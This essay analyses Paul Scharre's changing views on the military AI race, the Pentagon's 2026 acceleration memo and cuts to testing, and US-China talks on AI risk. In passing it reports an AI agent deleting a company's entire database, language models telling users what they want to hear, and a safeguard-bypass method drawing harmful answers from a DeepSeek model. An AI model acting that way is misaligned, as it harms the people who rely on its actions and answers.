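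Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. Seven "pace-setting projects" had to show results within six months. One of them was to develop AI agents for planning campaigns and carrying out attacks. The project leaders had to report monthly on how fast they were deploying systems. The memo sets no comparable measure for accidents or failures.

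Scharre had worried that governments would sacrifice testing without admitting it, perhaps even to themselves. Hegseth openly chose to sacrifice it and gave the race as his reason. His order is much better evidence for Scharre's claim than the hypothetical case in "Killer Apps", though it doesn't show how many tests the department has since dropped.

However, the race may not explain the whole policy. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that the Biden administration's 2023 strategy also emphasised rapid adoption of commercial AI. The new strategy does not mention ethical use, but it does not explicitly withdraw the department's long-standing preference for human control over weapons.

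### The case for moving fast

Hegseth mainly argued that American companies improve their models so quickly that a slow military wastes its country's advantage. A model that the Pentagon takes two years to approve is obsolete when it arrives. He also thought early use would reveal faults, because the department could give its personnel AI, collect their feedback "within days not years" and send out corrections. That would partly solve the problem Scharre had identified, that militaries get little realistic feedback in peacetime. But feedback from office work or exercises won't reveal how a system behaves when an enemy is trying to deceive it.

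Some critics of the strategy agree that the old system was too slow. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that many of the barriers were "long overdue for removal". Certifying that software is secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, while companies update AI models every few months. The Senate Appropriations Committee has also complained about slow procurement and about how little the military has learned from recent wars.

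Those who see delay as the greater danger also point to the rival. Will Roper, then the Air Force's chief of acquisition, wrote in 2020 that the only thing worse than fearing AI was "fearing not having it". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress in 2023 that a pause in American development would give power to adversaries "who do not share our values", although he also warned of grave risks from AI. If a war is close and the rival's systems work, an army that is still testing its own may lose soldiers or the war.

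This argument justifies speed, but cutting tests is only one way to gain it. Kane and Chaudhry would make security approvals faster and keep an independent check on whether a system works. They argue that this would speed up adoption, because soldiers avoid systems they don't trust. A bad system can also harm the side that fields it. In 2003, Patriot air defence batteries operating largely automatically shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew, even though the Patriot had been tested for decades.

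### What happened to testing

In May 2025, eight months before the memo, Hegseth roughly halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office and gave it seven days to make the cuts. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. It hasn't adapted its methods to AI models that change every few months. The unit responsible for AI assurance (checking that systems are reliable and controllable) also lost staff as it began to build clearer testing procedures.

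A June 2026 presidential memorandum made assurance one of its four pillars, but it named no office to do the work and provided no money. Congress had authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee, and by August the department had missed its deadlines for all three. It had also missed the July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, so the strategy had weakened oversight without clearly delivering the promised speed.

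Meanwhile the military was using AI in combat. In the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through a targeting system called Maven, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets. In the most recent public test results, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven may have improved a lot since then, but Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody can say how many of its identifications during the campaign were correct. An American strike on an Iranian school killed 156 people, but they report that the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a discrete AI error.

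Talk of an AI race can't be the only explanation for the loss of testing capacity. The testing office oversees weapons of all kinds, most of which have little to do with AI, so a general wish to shrink the bureaucracy could explain the cut equally well. Kane and Chaudhry attribute the assurance unit's losses to a buyout programme and an order to return to the office. But President Trump had made "global AI dominance" official policy in January 2025, so the race framing predates the cuts. A fairer test would be whether AI programmes have since lost more oversight than weapons that nobody claims to be racing to build.

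### Has China responded?

Defense One reported that China and Russia were already speeding up their adoption of AI when Hegseth issued the memo. Their speedup is consistent with a race, but the memo can't have prompted it. Chinese leaders have used competitive language for years. In 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and in 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony.

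Abiri sees signs that this framing has affected Chinese regulation. Beijing's 2023 rules for generative AI dropped a licensing requirement that had been in the draft but kept security assessments and strict content controls. He acknowledges that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial, because its internal debates are closed to outsiders. The rules cover products for the public, so they are not evidence of how the Chinese military tests its weapons.

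China might cut testing regardless of what Americans say. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up, expected Russia and China to test their AI systems less rigorously than the United States before fielding them. If they would do so for their own reasons, more careful language in Washington would change little. Scharre thought that costly actions, such as investing in testing, could reassure other countries more than words. By the same reasoning, a Chinese planner could learn more from the decision to halve the testing office than from the phrase "arms race".

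## What came of the call for cooperation, and how did Scharre's advice change?

In 2019, Scharre called for joint funding of safety research and for talks with China and Russia. Governments have since taken some small steps towards such talks. Scharre's attention has shifted, and his 2026 essay on the subject is mostly about how the American military can adopt AI faster than its rivals.

### How well the Cold War precedents carry over

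Agreements like the Cold War limits on nuclear delivery systems, one of Scharre's precedents, work best when each side can check on the other. Satellites can photograph missile silos and inspectors can count missiles. But a drone that chooses its own targets may look the same as one that a pilot steers, and its owner can use a software update to change how it behaves.

Scharre acknowledged this problem in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), which he wrote with the political scientist Michael Horowitz. They wrote that outsiders' inability to inspect an autonomous system's programming was a major hurdle for arms control. The National Security Commission on AI went further that year in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, calling arms control for AI weapons "technically unverifiable" for the time being. It wanted the Departments of Defense and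 Energy to develop ways to show other countries that a weapon works as intended without revealing operational details.

Scharre's other precedent was that Washington had encouraged nuclear powers to adopt safeguards against unauthorised use. The best known is the permissive action link, a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. The United States offered to share this technology, according to CSET's *Great powers must talk to each other about AI*. This precedent avoids the problem of verification, because locking its weapons makes a state safer whatever its rival does.

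However, making an AI weapon safer often makes it more effective, whereas a lock does not make a warhead more destructive. A drone that can reliably tell a hospital from an airfield is less likely to bomb a hospital by mistake, but it is also better at destroying airfields. Imbrie and Kania described this trade-off in December 2019 in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*. Working with rivals on safety could prevent accidents and miscalculation, but it could also help them field AI weapons sooner.

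Choosing the subjects of cooperation carefully can limit this drawback. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) considers non-technical subjects less risky, such as how to manage risks, which capabilities should count as "red lines", and how to run a government safety institute. Even some of these might speed up AI development, just as seat belts and brakes let people drive faster.

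### Proposals from 2019 to 2021

Eight months after "Killer Apps", *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019) called the arms race framing wrong and counterproductive. Pascal and Hwang thought it was unclear what "winning" in AI would mean. They wanted the United States to lead in AI, but also to hold official talks with China and Russia on AI safety, military uses and nuclear command. They also warned that governments that see AI as an arms race will be more reluctant to share data and software for purposes like disaster relief. They did not mention Scharre, and took some of their proposals from the National Security Commission's interim report.

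Imbrie and Kania had a more detailed plan. They wanted to start with common definitions, because the Chinese government's idea of AI safety includes threats to social stability as well as technical faults. Researchers from rival countries could then review each other's work and develop shared testing methods, for example for self-driving vehicles. Experts outside government would hold "Track 2" talks, which might later lead to talks between the militaries. If this went well, American, Chinese and Russian experts could work together on failsafe mechanisms, as a modern counterpart to permissive action links. According to Gupta's *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers (Research Summary)* (2020), they also wanted countries to understand how each weighs false positives against false negatives.

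Imbrie and Kania cited "Killer Apps" only in a footnote about accidents and unexpected behaviour. They did not credit Scharre with the idea of cooperating.

The National Security Commission's final report, in 2021, favoured both competition and caution. It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, arguing that Russian and Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones", according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. It also wanted the United States to declare publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to do the same. It recommended adding AI to existing security talks with Russia and starting similar talks with China. In both, American officials would explain how unsafe systems could start a war by accident and why rigorous testing matters.

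This is close to what Scharre had asked for, and his essay may have influenced some of these proposals. But the notes to the commission's chapter do not cite him, and the documents do not show any influence.

The commission also described its proposed nuclear pledges as a response to a prisoner's dilemma. Its reasoning fits an assurance game better, because it expected countries to have less reason to build risky launch systems if they were confident others were not doing so.

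### Three confidence-building measures

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that makes war by accident or misunderstanding less likely. It usually demands less than arms control, because states do not have to give up any weapons. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their leaders in 1963. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which limited dangerous manoeuvres and harassment by their navies and provided for regular consultations. Horowitz and Scharre looked for similar measures for military AI, but offered them as ideas for further study and did not specifically advocate any of them.

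One was an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. Suppose two countries' drones meet in disputed waters and one fires. The other country may not know whether a commander ordered the attack, the drone followed its programming in a situation nobody had foreseen, or it malfunctioned. Under an agreement, both countries would know in advance how such drones should behave. For example, if every country programmed its drones to fire only when fired upon, no drone should fire first. The militaries could also tell each other about planned deployments and use a hotline when something went wrong.

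The agreement would largely avoid the problem of inspecting software, because other countries can see what a drone does even if they cannot read its code. It would fail if breaking the rules brought too great an advantage. In the First World War, submarines could not follow the old rules for stopping merchant ships without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, so navies abandoned the rules. China and the United States signed agreements on air and sea encounters in 1998 and 2014, but incidents between their forces continued.

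Another measure more directly addresses Scharre's worry about testing. A government would publish how it tests military AI, without revealing technical details or what its weapons can do. If rivals believed it, they would have less reason to fear that it was rushing. But publishing these methods could teach an adversary to build more reliable weapons. Governments would have to decide whether they would rather a rival's AI be reliable or prone to accidents.

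Their simplest measure was a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions. It would rule out a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills a country's leaders. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automated version called Perimeter. The promise would be hard to verify, but Horowitz and Scharre saw little harm in that. Most countries would sign only if they already meant to keep humans in control, and a country that wants this for its own reasons can commit to it even if others cheat.

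The promise is least attractive to a country that fears losing its leaders or weapons in a first strike. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly argues that countries confident they could strike back have less reason to take risks with AI in their nuclear forces.

### What governments agreed to

In February 2023 the United States presented the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at a summit in The Hague. By 1 November, 32 states had endorsed it, according to Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), and the number soon reached 45. Under the declaration, states should comply with international law, keep military AI within a responsible human chain of command, and test systems rigorously throughout their life. But it is not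 legally binding, and most of the prominent signatories were American allies and partners. China was not among the 45, according to SCMP's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November, at a meeting in Peru, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement resembles the promise that Horowitz and Scharre had described. Like that promise, it required little of either country but included no way to check compliance.

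The two sides discussed AI again during trade talks in September 2026, holding "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later Xi visited Donald Trump in Washington. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the White House text, which calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese text, which calls it AI. The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but said analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

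The channel is the closest thing yet to what Scharre had proposed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each country should be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its models. But by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A warning may also come too late to prevent an accident, since a country would send it after something had gone wrong. Neither country seems likely to admit to a failure in a secret weapon or hacking tool.

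On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write the text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments left open whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

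### Would China follow?

In September 2026, leaders of AI companies proposed slowing AI development. The proposal was about companies, but it would affect militaries too, because they now get much of their AI from the commercial sector. The usual objection is that China would not follow, so a slowdown would only give away the American lead.

Scharre wrote in 2026 that Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, so Chinese companies could catch up quickly if American companies stopped. But he also wrote that Chinese companies keep up partly by training their models on the outputs of American ones. If so, a slowdown in the United States would also slow China somewhat, even if Beijing agreed to nothing.

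Some evidence suggests that China would cooperate. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, called for confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI, modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The National Security Commission noted that Chinese experts had taken an active part in unofficial talks on the safety of military AI. A Chinese arms control association, like Scharre, contributed a discussion paper to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Militarization of Artificial Intelligence*. At talks with Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

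There is also substantial evidence on the other side. For nearly a decade, China resisted American attempts to set up a regular dialogue on strategic security, and it stayed out of the 2023 declaration. Chinese companies have also released models with weak safeguards. In tests by US government researchers, a common method of getting around safeguards drew harmful answers from a DeepSeek model 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for American models.

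China's leaders therefore seem willing to discuss AI safety and to make promises that require them to give up little. Nobody has yet tested whether they would accept a limit that required a larger sacrifice in return for an American one. The assumption that Washington wants restraint and Beijing is blocking it also looks doubtful after Shenzhen.

### Scharre's advice from 2021 to 2026

Scharre has long thought that a military can adopt AI too slowly as well as too quickly. He and Horowitz described both risks in 2021, but they were more worried about haste. They wrote that extra work to make sure a system performs properly has little downside in peacetime.

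In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre focused more on how countries gain power through AI. The four battlegrounds are data, computing power, talent and the institutions that put AI to use. He also returned to his earlier warning about a race to the bottom on safety.

When Scharre described the "adoption competition" to Luisa Rodriguez in late 2025, he also worried that risk-tolerant hackers would use unpredictable AI agents more aggressively than cautious defenders would. This is a problem for anyone who recommends caution, because the careless side may gain an advantage before its tools fail.

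In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), written after the war with Iran, Scharre focused on how militaries adopt new technology. He argued that the United States no longer has a clear technological advantage in drones or AI and cannot expect to regain one. Other militaries will soon have models as good as those the Americans used in Iran, so what matters is who first learns to use them well. Britain, for example, invented the aircraft carrier but fell behind Japan and the United States, partly because it put the air force in charge of naval aviation.

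He therefore wanted to slow China down and speed up the Pentagon. In January 2026 the Trump administration had approved sales of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, to China. Scharre wanted it to restore the ban, work with Japan and the Netherlands to tighten controls on chip-making equipment, and impose sanctions on Chinese entities that illicitly copy American models. He hoped these measures could extend a three-month lead to 18 months.

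At home, he wanted the military to replace its deliberate peacetime habits with a wartime approach, fielding equipment quickly and continuing to improve it. His example was the armoured vehicles that protected American troops from roadside bombs. The Pentagon took years to invest enough in them, but after Robert Gates, then defence secretary, made them a priority in 2007, the military fielded 10,000 in about a year and a half. Scharre called several steps in Hegseth's January memo, including the board that can waive rules, "welcome moves".

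He added that speed would not be enough. Language models make things up and tell users what they want to hear, and he mentioned an AI agent that had deleted a company's entire database in nine seconds. He wanted guardrails for AI systems, training for the people who use them, and benchmarks and tests developed with industry. Working with industry would require the Pentagon to repair its relations with AI companies. Anthropic had wanted to restrict the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk". Scharre thought senior defence officials had mismanaged the dispute.

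Much of this is consistent with "Killer Apps". In 2019 Scharre already thought it logical to invest in AI in response to a rival and worried about the rift between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley. He has continued to describe AI as powerful but flawed and to ask for better tests.

His view of haste has changed more. In 2019 he thought the greater danger was that governments would rush, but in 2026 he warned that the United States would lose its military edge by moving too slowly. The wartime approach he now recommends is hard to reconcile with his 2021 warning that war is when militaries are most tempted to cut testing. He praised the board that waives rules but did not mention that the same memo lists testing among the obstacles to remove. He also proposed that the Pentagon track its computing power, how many people use AI and how heavily they use it. He wanted it to assess whether AI makes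 work more accurate, but he did not ask it to count accidents.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if they apply to different systems. Much of what Scharre wants to accelerate is purchasing, access to data and the everyday use of language models by military staff. Somebody can usually correct a chatbot's mistake in a report, so trying chatbots early makes sense. In 2019 he worried about weapons and hacking tools, whose first serious failure could be a disaster. But he does not make this distinction clearly in 2026, and the strategy he partly endorsed covers both kinds of system.

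Unlike "Killer Apps", Scharre's 2026 essay does not propose talks with China or Russia. He may have left them out because he was writing about military advantage, and he did not say that he had changed his mind about them. Chip controls do not rule out talks, since Trump and Xi agreed on the AI dialogue despite their countries' disputes over technology.

A longer lead could even make the United States safer if it used the extra time for testing, as the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues suggests. Scharre would use that time to let cybersecurity experts prepare and the military adopt new AI. He also speaks of a race more freely than he once advised officials to. He sceptically puts the "AI race" with China in quotation marks, but writes that the right policies would give Washington a small lead in "a constant race".
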